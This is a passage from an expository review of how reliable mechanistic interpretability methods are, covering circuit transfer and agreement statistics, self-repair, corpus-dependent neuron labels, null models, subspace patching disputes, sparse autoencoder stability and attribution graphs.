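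The researchers also estimated that the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. These figures are approximate because the comparisons share circuits and samples. The test also can't detect differences in which token positions use an edge or in what information the edge carries. Franco and colleagues found a difference in the information carried in GPT-2 small, where the same name mover head receives different signals for the two name orders.

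A second experiment produced another 75 circuits for subject–verb agreement, using prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold", which calls for "are" rather than "is". The main comparison used three bands with matched word lengths. Circuits again transferred well, with own-band advantages of 0.2 to 1.9 points, and only the advantage in Pythia-410M was statistically significant. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

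This experiment supports the size explanation for the lopsided transfer in the copying task. The rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger here, and the direction of better transfer reversed in four of the five models. But the experiment is a weaker test of whether circuits with different structures perform the same computation, since word frequency hardly changed the structures. Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped about as much as circuits from different samples of the same band. The researchers didn't repeat the swaps of internal states on this task.

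### Comparing answers prompt by prompt

Mahale disputes the idea that different circuits are interchangeable. In the multiverse analysis of IOI in GPT-2 small, pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, meaning that both were right or both were wrong. Agreement alone can mislead, because two accurate circuits will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected if the circuits' successes were unrelated. Suppose two circuits each answer 80 of 100 prompts correctly. If their successes are unrelated, both should be right on 64 prompts and both wrong on 4, so c is 0.68.

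| Both right | Both wrong | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 75 | 15 | 90% | 0.69 |
| 64 | 4 | 68% | 0.00 |

Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, so they agreed barely more than by chance. As the circuits grew, agreement rose from 52% to 92% along with their accuracy, but kappa never exceeded 0.047. Mahale concludes that the circuits are functionally different and that their instability can't be "one mechanism described in different words".

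This conclusion depends on whether the compared circuits were scored on the same prompts. Mahale's random seeds select the prompts, and the paper doesn't specify whether circuits from different seeds were scored on a common set. If they weren't, the calculation would pair results from unrelated prompts and push kappa towards zero. With five seeds and two prompt variants, only about a tenth of the pairs would share both a seed and a variant.

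The copying study has a similar anomaly. In models with more than 70 million parameters, its circuits agreed on 78 to 93% of prompts, but kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band and between 0.15 and 0.27 for circuits from different bands. It would be strange if circuits found on the same kind of word agreed less. But same-band pairs always came from different samples of words, each with its own test prompts, so mismatched prompts could explain this result too. Mahale copied the agreement measures from that study.

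| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Tasks | Copying, with a smaller study of agreement | IOI |
| Search | ACDC | EAP and related methods |
| Differences between circuits | Words in the prompts | Prompts and most analysis settings |
| Circuit accuracy | 80–97% above 70M (copying) | 51–95%, rising with size |
| Agreement | 78–93% above 70M (copying) | 60% |
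| Kappa | Near 0 within a band, 0.15–0.27 across bands | 0.015 |

The studies conflict less than the gap between 60% and 93% suggests. The Darmstadt researchers kept the settings fixed for each model and compared circuits that mostly worked. Mahale varied the settings and included many tiny circuits that did little better than chance at choosing between two names. Two circuits whose answers are close to random should have a kappa near zero, so low agreement between them isn't evidence against a claim about working circuits.

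Mahale's accurate circuits are a more serious challenge if they did answer the same prompts, but even then a low kappa would show only that they fail on different prompts. When two circuits are each right on 95 of 100 prompts and share one of their five errors, they agree on 92% of prompts but have a kappa of only 0.16. They could still use the same mechanism and fail on different prompts because the corrupted values outside them interfere differently. High agreement is equally inconclusive, since two different mechanisms that almost always succeed will agree on almost every prompt. Comparing the size of the circuits' logit differences on identical prompts would reveal more than counting right and wrong answers.

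### Results that are steadier than edges

Some results depend on many edges at once, so changing a few of them makes little difference. For example, the steering vectors in *CircuitSteer* had cosine similarities of about 0.9 or more across random seeds, even though many edges changed. A feature can lose an edge and still contribute to the vector through another, and the method links only features whose directions are somewhat similar. The effect on behaviour was also steady, with steering reducing the toxicity score by 0.175 on average and a standard deviation of 0.011 between seeds.

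The vectors were much less stable when the researchers changed the contrast texts. The method looks for features that are more common in examples of a behaviour than in contrasting examples. When general web text replaced the non-toxic prompts, edge overlap fell to 0.07 and cosine similarity to 0.60, but steering still reduced toxicity. For sycophancy, general text gave cosines of 0.33 to 0.35 and steering had no effect, because the contrast no longer shared the multiple-choice format. Even another sample of ordinary contrast prompts for sycophancy reduced the cosine to 0.45 and removed most of the steering effect. Averaging keeps a vector stable when individual edges change, but not when the contrast texts define the behaviour differently.

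A description of what the heads do may also stay accurate for more of training than a list of heads. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models through training on 300 billion tokens. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over such roles, and the model's performance on IOI stayed stable.

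To see whether the algorithm had also changed, Tigges and colleagues measured three links in it: from the name movers and related heads to the output, from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, and from the heads that detect repetition to the S-inhibition heads. They calculated the effect of ablating each group as a share of the effect of ablating every component that could have played the same role. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They changed little during training, and the same links were important in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

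This is good evidence that the general algorithm stays the same when the particular heads change, but it doesn't rule out considerable variation. The researchers selected heads that already fitted the expected roles, so another mechanism could account for part of the remaining effect. Pythia-160M also lacked one type of repetition-detecting head found in the larger models. The tasks were simple, and harder ones may allow a wider choice of algorithms. All the models came from one family trained on the same data.

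### When other components take over

Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may help keep performance steady when heads change roles. The original IOI study found a form of self-repair in the backup heads, which start copying names when researchers remove the main name movers. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a language model with seven billion parameters, using factual prompts such as one about the sport a person plays.

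They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output directly adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and recompute the later layers. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablating a layer can also disrupt later ones.

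Suppose an attention layer adds 2.0 to the answer's logit. After researchers ablate it, a later attention layer adds 0.9 more than before, and MLP blocks that normally lower the logit subtract 0.5 less. The logit falls by only 0.6, so the ablation makes the layer look less than a third as important as its direct effect suggests. McGrath and colleagues saw both kinds of compensation in a model trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. The compensation therefore wasn't simply a learned response to losing parts.

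Self-repair can therefore make circuit searches unstable, since whether ACDC keeps a main head or its backup may depend on the order in which it tests them. Both circuits can work on new prompts and give the same answers, so transfer tests can't distinguish them. But only the circuit with the main head describes what the model normally does. Researchers would also need to check whether each component is active in an ordinary run, with nothing removed.

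Even in an ordinary run, a layer's direct effect can be a misleading measure of how much the layer matters. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in much of the network tended to reverse part of the previous layer's contribution. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, and the next layer adjusted its correction to the strength of the previous layer's output. The next layer may therefore partly cancel a large direct effect. The pattern wasn't found in GPT-2, so direct effects measured there may be easier to interpret than those in newer models.

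## How people assign meaning to a model's components

After a circuit search, a researcher or another language model still has to work out what each part of the circuit does. This step can add as much uncertainty as the search. In the tiny XOR network, for example, one circuit had hundreds of valid interpretations.

### From examples to a label

Researchers usually run a large collection of texts through the model and find the passages on which a component is most active. For an attention head, they also check which tokens it attends to. They look for something the passages have in common, write a short label such as "copies names", and intervene on the component to see whether the model's behaviour changes as they would expect from the label.

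Labelling a component requires judgement about which corpus to use, how many passages to read, how broad to make the label, and which result would count against it. Attention patterns are especially easy to over-interpret. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes early experiments in which researchers removed heads with very high attention weights and performance hardly changed. Heads that attended strongly to neighbouring tokens were among the least important, while heads that attended more weakly to rare words were essential.

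A label can also be too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the examples of "animals" for a neuron that responds only to dogs, and "black cat" for one that responds to all cats. Common tests can miss labels that are too broad. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a language model receives a label and 25 snippets of text, made up of the 10 that activate the component most and 15 random ones, and has to pick out the 10. The label "animals" would do well on this test even for the dog neuron, because few random snippets mention any animal. The test would be more likely to catch the mistake if it included snippets about other animals, such as cats and horses.

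Even correct labels may not distinguish one component from another. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) re-examined 722 learned features that an expert had labelled by hand. The expert had labelled 101 of them "plural nouns", in 18 layers of two models. The expert's notes show that some of these features respond mainly in algebra or scientific text, which the label leaves out.

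### One neuron, three meanings

The best-known demonstration that labels depend on the corpus is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). The paper examined which sentences most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and bags. Each corpus suggested a clear label for the neuron, but the three labels were unrelated.

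The researchers then studied more neurons on four corpora totaling about 625,000 sentences. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences activated a neuron, lay far along a random direction in the model's activation space, or were a random sample from the corpus.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
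|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora. The sample included only 25 sets of sentences for neurons, but the comparison with random directions makes the result hard to dismiss. If people find patterns in random directions as often as in neurons, finding a pattern for a neuron is no evidence that the neuron detects it.

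Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. The corpora occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the extreme sentences in any direction differ from one corpus to another. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the extreme sentences from one corpus tend to resemble each other regardless of direction. Finally, some people see patterns more readily than others, and annotators' averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set.

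Some of the patterns were real. For 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs checked, in all four corpora, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose, which would almost never happen by chance. Reading only the top ten sentences is a poor way to find such patterns, because those sentences may have several other things in common.

### Testing labels on text that didn't produce them

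Recent work finds that the interpretation of features also depends on the data. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that a feature may respond to several kinds of text, and that its label largely depends on which kind appears among the top examples. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of automated labelling, reports that the corpus can also determine which features receive a score.

One remedy is to test words directly instead of relying on a corpus to contain them. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a labelling agent that puts candidate tokens from the model's vocabulary into short templates and records which ones activate a feature. For one feature, the public database Neuronpedia held 45 examples, mostly of the word "the". The agent's first pass found 22 tokens that activated the feature, none of which appeared in those examples. Together with related forms in Italian,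 French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew, these tokens suggested that the feature responds to expressions of location. Short templates can still miss a feature that responds only to a long passage.

An attention head's label needs a similar test on new prompts. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) examined heads that passed three common checks: removing the head harmed the behaviour, its output contained the relevant information, and restoring its value on the same prompt repaired the damage. Passing did not guarantee that the head's computation would carry over cleanly to another prompt. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models learn, recommends testing explanations on data where the supposed mechanism should still work but likely shortcuts should fail. Under this test, a head labelled "copies names" would have to copy names even when the names and sentence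 structures are unfamiliar.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. If 10,000 places contain only noise and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 500 will look active.

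Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that AI interpretability has a similar problem. They collect studies in which the following methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights:

- saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output
- probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations
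- sparse autoencoders, which learn the features
- circuit discovery
- causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to the steps of an algorithm

In one demonstration, a probe on a randomly initialised BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. A random network still gives different words different activations, so some information about the review survives. The probe's accuracy is real, but it isn't evidence that the network learned anything about sentiment.

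To guard against this mistake, the researchers propose comparing each result with a null model, a version of the network that lacks the learned mechanism. They run the same method on B networks with random weights and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random computation rarely produces a result this good. In the sentiment experiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.

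With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048. A layer's result would therefore not be significant at the usual 5% threshold if even one random network matched it. This makes the sentiment result weak evidence that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment, especially since the trained model's advantage grew in later layers.

Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar", and they want researchers to treat explanations as statistical hypotheses more generally. Researchers would first specify which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error:

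L(e) = E[D(true answer to q, answer from e)]

Here q is a question about the model, such as how ablating a certain head changes the output. D measures the error, and E averages it over the questions. Researchers can estimate L from a sample of questions and report how uncertain the estimate is. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, researchers can't use the chosen questions to distinguish between them.

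Comparing a label with specific rival labels is more informative than comparing it with random weights, because a label can easily pass the random-weights comparison and still be too broad or fit only one corpus. For example, a researcher could test whether "copies names" predicts the effects of interventions better than "copies any repeated word".

### The dispute over subspace patching

Interventions should protect researchers from labels that merely correlate with a component's activity, but they can mislead too. Many researchers believe that models represent a feature, such as which of two names came first, as a direction in activation space. To test a direction, they copy only the value along it from one run into another:

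new activation = old activation + (p′ − p) v

Here v is a unit vector in the chosen direction, and p and p′ are the values along v in the two runs. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns v by looking for a direction along which patching changes the output as intended.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how such a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. Their example is a network that copies its input through three hidden units, with

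output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The first unit is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed. Only the third carries the signal. The table shows the result of patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, no patch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5, no patch | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
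| Input 1, patched along h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along h₁ and h₂ equally | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches change the output to 5. The second does so through h₂, which no ordinary input activates. It works because h₁ differs between the runs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to h₂.

The researchers looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on IOI. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names, once in an MLP block that earlier work had found unimportant and once in the residual stream. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means the patch removed it completely.

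| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

In the MLP block, the learned direction had a large effect even though copying the whole block had almost none. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that this direction is an illusion and that the direction in the residual stream is genuine.

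Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their group developed DAS, and they regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information. They argue that if removing the disconnected part is the test, h₃, the direction everyone accepts, would also fail. They calculate that patching only the connected part of h₃ gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

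The patching formula requires rescaling the shortened vector to length one, which this calculation doesn't do. With rescaling, the output is 5 and h₃ passes the test. But the supposedly illusory direction also passes, because this small network's output depends on only one direction in its hidden layer. The example therefore can't show whether the test separates genuine directions from illusory ones.

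Wu and colleagues' stronger argument is that an explanation should be judged by how well it lets researchers predict and control the model's behaviour through interventions. Patching the MLP direction made the model choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, so by that standard there was no successful explanation to call an illusion. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Circuits often spread a signal over several components, so a component matters if patching it removes almost half of the model's preference for one name over the other, even if that rarely changes the answer by itself.

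Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* why part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. In the MLP block, the learned direction had an effect of 47% and the whole state −8%, so the rest of the state must have contributed roughly −55%. Training can favour such directions because DAS usually rewards larger effects without limit. In one model's judgements of film reviews, the learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the network's own effect, most of the excess disappeared.

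A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that a direction carries a feature. An effect larger than that of the whole activation also does not prove that the direction is illusory, since the accepted direction in the residual stream had one too. The residual-stream direction has better support because it keeps nearly all its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and because it lies between the heads that write the signal and those that read it.

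Control is the right standard for someone who wants to change a model's behaviour, provided the intervention works on new prompts. But control alone doesn't show where the model stores something. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the model's weights, which helps explain why researchers can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it. Conversely, Barez and colleagues point out that finding a real mechanism doesn't guarantee reliable control over the behaviour.

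### Two explanations of one small network

Researchers can disagree about a component's role even when they know everything about the task. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached conflicting conclusions about networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group. If the group is all the ways to reorder five objects, for example, the network receives two reorderings and has to give the result of doing one after the other. One paper concluded that the network represents reorderings as matrices and multiplies them. The other concluded that its neurons sort reorderings into classes, such as all those that move a certain object to a certain place, and use these classes to narrow down the answer.

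Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) reconciled the two papers in a third, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found that both papers described real properties of individual neurons, but neither fully explained how the neurons work together. They tested their own account by turning it into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. For about half of 100 networks, the program guaranteed an accuracy near 100% in about a third of the time needed to check every input. It gave no guarantee for the rest, many of which did not fit the account. A similar program based on the second paper's explanation gave no guarantee for any network.

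The second paper supported its explanation with interventions. The third team repeated them on a network that the explanation could not fit, and the results still seemed to support the explanation. The original results were therefore only weak evidence for it, although the interventions could have refuted it.

Lan and colleagues blame inconsistent methods for the conflict and propose continuous review alongside peer review. On a shared platform, researchers could post replications, negative results and criticisms of a paper at any time. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, such as testing every method on a null model. Software would track which claims depend on which assumptions, so that when an assumption fails, readers can see which claims are in doubt.

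The platform could reveal such conflicts sooner, but its designers have not yet tested it, and researchers would have to spend time checking other people's work. It also wouldn't replace the kind of analysis that resolved the group dispute, where the main problem was that both explanations were incomplete. Lan and colleagues themselves warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

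### What automation changes

Mechanistic interpretability takes much manual work, and critics complain that its results depend on who does it. Language-model agents can now do much of this work. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which separate agents propose a hypothesis, run experiments, check the results and decide what to revise. The agents draw on a database of 13,000 studies and a library of 32 methods. People set the objective and the criteria for success.

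In one case study, Mechanist examined how models separate facts from other people's beliefs. A prompt might say that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey, and then ask either where the final is or where James believes it is. In Pythia-1B, setting one attention head to zero cut accuracy on questions about James's belief from 86% to 34%. Setting three other heads to zero cut accuracy on factual questions from 78% to 21%. Mechanist labelled all four "belief heads".

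The ablations show that these heads matter, but not that their label is correct. A head that just copies a place name from the prompt could also help with questions about James's belief, and heads that favour remembered facts over the prompt could help with the other kind of question. Testing these explanations requires new prompts, such as ones that mention a second city that nobody believes is the answer.

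Automation reduces labour. It can also remove some inconsistency, because the agents follow written rules, and they save their plans and results so that others can repeat the work more easily. Mechanist also checks whether supported conclusions hold when it changes the method, the dataset or the model, a step people often skip because it takes so long. Agents can also examine published work. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an agent that evaluates interpretability studies by running their code. The agent found missing evaluation scripts and a broken file in research by people, and frequent execution failures in research by other agents.

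A person or an agent still chooses the data, the methods and the wording of the label, and these choices shape the explanation. In automated labelling, the instructions to the language model contain part of that judgement. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* prompts the model to "Focus on the common pattern across all examples", but also to admit when the pattern is unclear. The annotators in the BERT study found patterns easily without such encouragement.

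The stopping point is another choice. Mechanist revises its hypotheses and experiments until the conclusions are "sufficiently reliable and robust" or it uses up its revision budget. This is sensible for exploration, but repeated revision also gives a false hypothesis more chances to pass, much as testing thousands of brain locations produced apparent activity in a dead salmon. Checking a conclusion on several datasets helps less if the system can revise the hypothesis after seeing the results. A stricter procedure would withhold some prompts and models from the system, fix the label and criteria beforehand, and run the final test once. Researchers would also need to report the failed attempts, which an automated system can easily record.

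## Whether learned features and attribution graphs remove the dependence

Attention heads and MLP blocks are coarse units. An MLP block in a modern model contains thousands of neurons and takes part in almost everything the model does, so including the block in a circuit explains little about what the block contributes. Since 2023, many researchers have instead built circuits from learned features, which are directions in a model's activations that ideally each represent one concept. These circuits can be easier to read, but researchers have to train a second network to find the features, which involves new choices.

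### How researchers learn features

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate these directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as

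z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × R(z)

Here h is an activation vector from the language model, and z gives the strength of each feature. The encoder (W_enc and b_enc) computes z, which is usually much longer than h, and the function σ sets most entries of z to zero. The decoder (W_dec and b_dec) rebuilds the activation as ĥ by adding up the directions of the active features. The full set of directions is the feature dictionary. The loss penalises errors in ĥ, and its R(z) term penalises too much feature activity at once. In the ReLU design, R(z) is the sum of the feature strengths. TopK designs keep only the k strongest features.

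The sparsity penalty can favour features that the language model doesn't represent as single units. Suppose a model represents "red" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so a red square is (1, 1). Two features, each with a strength of 1, rebuild this vector exactly, at a penalty of 2α. A single "red square" feature pointing along (0.71, 0.71) also rebuilds it, with a strength of 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41α. Training will favour the combined feature if the SAE's dictionary has room for it and red squares are common enough in the training data. A different dictionary size or corpus could therefore change the features even though the language model stays the same.

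An SAE describes the activations at one place in the model, but circuits also have to pass through MLP blocks. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), point out that an SAE feature typically combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which can make the circuits intractably large. A transcoder avoids this by imitating the block. It reads the block's input x and learns to predict the block's output:

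loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + α × R(z)

where ŷ is the transcoder's prediction. Researchers can then trace connections between features without going through the individual neurons. The disadvantage is that a transcoder only has to match the block's output, so it may compute it in a different way.

### What happens when only the seed changes

If SAEs recovered the features a model uses, two training runs on the same data should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7,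 which means an angle of at most about 45 degrees.

Two SAEs trained on an MLP block in Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine Pythia runs, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries had found that more than 90% of features were shared.

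Some features that appeared in only one run were meaningful. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted where it would be active with a score of 0.865, compared with an average of 0.72. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, so a researcher who trained only that SAE would probably have missed the legal feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the model's own features.

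Gerasimov and colleagues report a more favourable result. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other runs. Most features appeared in either nearly every run or almost none. The 75% figure is not directly comparable with 42%, because the model, layer type and dictionary size differ, and this test compared only decoder directions.

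The unstable features also mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their labels more often described word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. The researchers removed four unstable features for each stable one to allow for this difference in activity, but removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions. A circuit made of influential features might therefore be more reproducible than the dictionary as a whole.

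The researchers also found that unstable features occupy a similar region of activation space in every run. They suggest that each SAE divides this region into features differently. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one run did almost as well on another, which supports this explanation. However, the region's effective dimension is about 60% of the whole space, and even unrelated regions of that size would overlap considerably. Knowing that the region is stable is also less useful for explaining a circuit than knowing the individual features, because those features are the circuit's nodes.

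Pooling several runs makes dictionaries more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialised a new SAE with those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Some features became less reproducible during this step, so features that vary between runs can still help with reconstruction. The method also has the same weakness as voting on circuit edges. A feature can reappear because the training procedure is biased towards it, even if the model does not use it.

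### Dictionary size and training data

The features an SAE learns depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved the smaller SAE because they carried information it lacked, while others could replace features it already had. They also trained "meta-SAEs" on the feature directions and found that features from large dictionaries often broke down into combinations of features from smaller ones, as "red square" does into "red" and "square". Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and the features in large ones are often not basic units. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a size that suits the task or looking for another unit.

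The amount of training data matters too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with SAEs trained on 500 million. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B. A feature has a consistent partner if the encoder and decoder pairings both match it to the same feature in the 500-million SAE. It has a close match if both cosine similarities also exceed 0.7.

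| SAE design | Training activations | Consistent partner | Close match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Even the smallest SAEs preserved the model's predictions well, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that a dictionary's features would reappear with more data. Loosely matched pairs of features could also have unrelated labels. One feature in the 5-million SAE seemed to respond to medical topics, while its match in the 500-million SAE seemed to respond to mathematics and code.

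The paper does not make clear how much of this effect comes from data and how much from training time. It describes the number of training steps as fixed, but also reports that each activation was used once, which at the stated batch size would take about 2,400 steps for 5 million activations and about 244,000 for 500 million. The runs probably started from the same random weights, since two of the three matched pairs in the paper have the same index number in both SAEs. Agreement might be even lower with different seeds.

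Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a random subset of the data and one trained on all of it will converge on the same features as the data grows. The proof assumes that only one dictionary minimises the loss, ignoring the order of its features. If several dictionaries do equally well, the two SAEs may learn different features however much data there is, which is the same identifiability problem that affects edge circuits.

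The choice of training activations affects the learned features even when the number of activations is fixed. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with a method that picks activations as far apart as possible. The varied sample produced features with better automatic labels in 79% of comparisons, but those features preserved the model's predictions less well. The sample also contained stronger activations, with an average length 29% above normal in the smallest Gemma sample. Features can thus become easier to label because the training data is less typical of the model's activity.

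The type of text used to train an SAE also matters. In a 2024 case study, Connor Kissane and colleagues examined the direction that a chat model uses when it refuses a request. SAEs trained on chat data captured this direction in fewer and clearer features than SAEs trained on general web text. An analyst who used only the web-text SAEs might have concluded that the model had no compact representation of refusal. Méloux and colleagues, in their argument for null models, note that SAEs can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, so easily labelled features don't prove that a model has learned anything.

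### How an attribution graph is made

Researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in March 2025 in two papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. An attribution graph shows how features influence each other and the output on a single prompt. The researchers make one in six steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and help to predict the output of that layer's MLP block and all later ones.
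2. Put these features in place of the MLP blocks. The result is called the replacement model.
3. Run the original model on the prompt. At each layer and position, add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction.
4. Freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at the values they had in that run. With the error terms included, the replacement now gives exactly the original output for this prompt.
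5. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, then remove the nodes and edges that contribute little.
6. Group related features by hand, label the groups, and test the labels by changing the features in the original model.

Freezing makes the calculation simple, because the only nonlinear steps left are inside the features themselves. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

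edge(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the strength of the source on this prompt, and w(s → t) adds up all the direct routes by which its output reaches the target's encoder. The total input to the target is the sum of these edges plus a constant.

In one example, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed Dallas features leading to Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To illustrate with invented numbers, if a feature that promotes "Austin" received 2.0 from Texas features, 1.4 from capital features and 0.6 from error terms, the graph would account for 85% of its input, and the other 15% would come from something the dictionary missed. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step had a causal role.

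The researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of the model's computation. Without error terms, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's only about half the time. The exact match after step 4 is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the features follow the model's own steps.

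Freezing attention also means that the graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. For IOI, this would leave out much of the explanation, since the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name mover heads attend. Some researchers are trying to fill this gap. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026), a forum post about GPT-2, describes separate transcoders for the query and key inputs to attention, with about 10 to 20 active features per token, and others for the value inputs and MLP blocks.

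### Which choices remain in a graph

An attribution graph avoids two of the choices that affect edge circuits. It covers one prompt, so researchers don't have to average over a dataset, and they don't need a corrupted prompt to calculate the edges. Unlike an ordinary circuit diagram, it also has error terms, which show how much of the computation the dictionary failed to capture.

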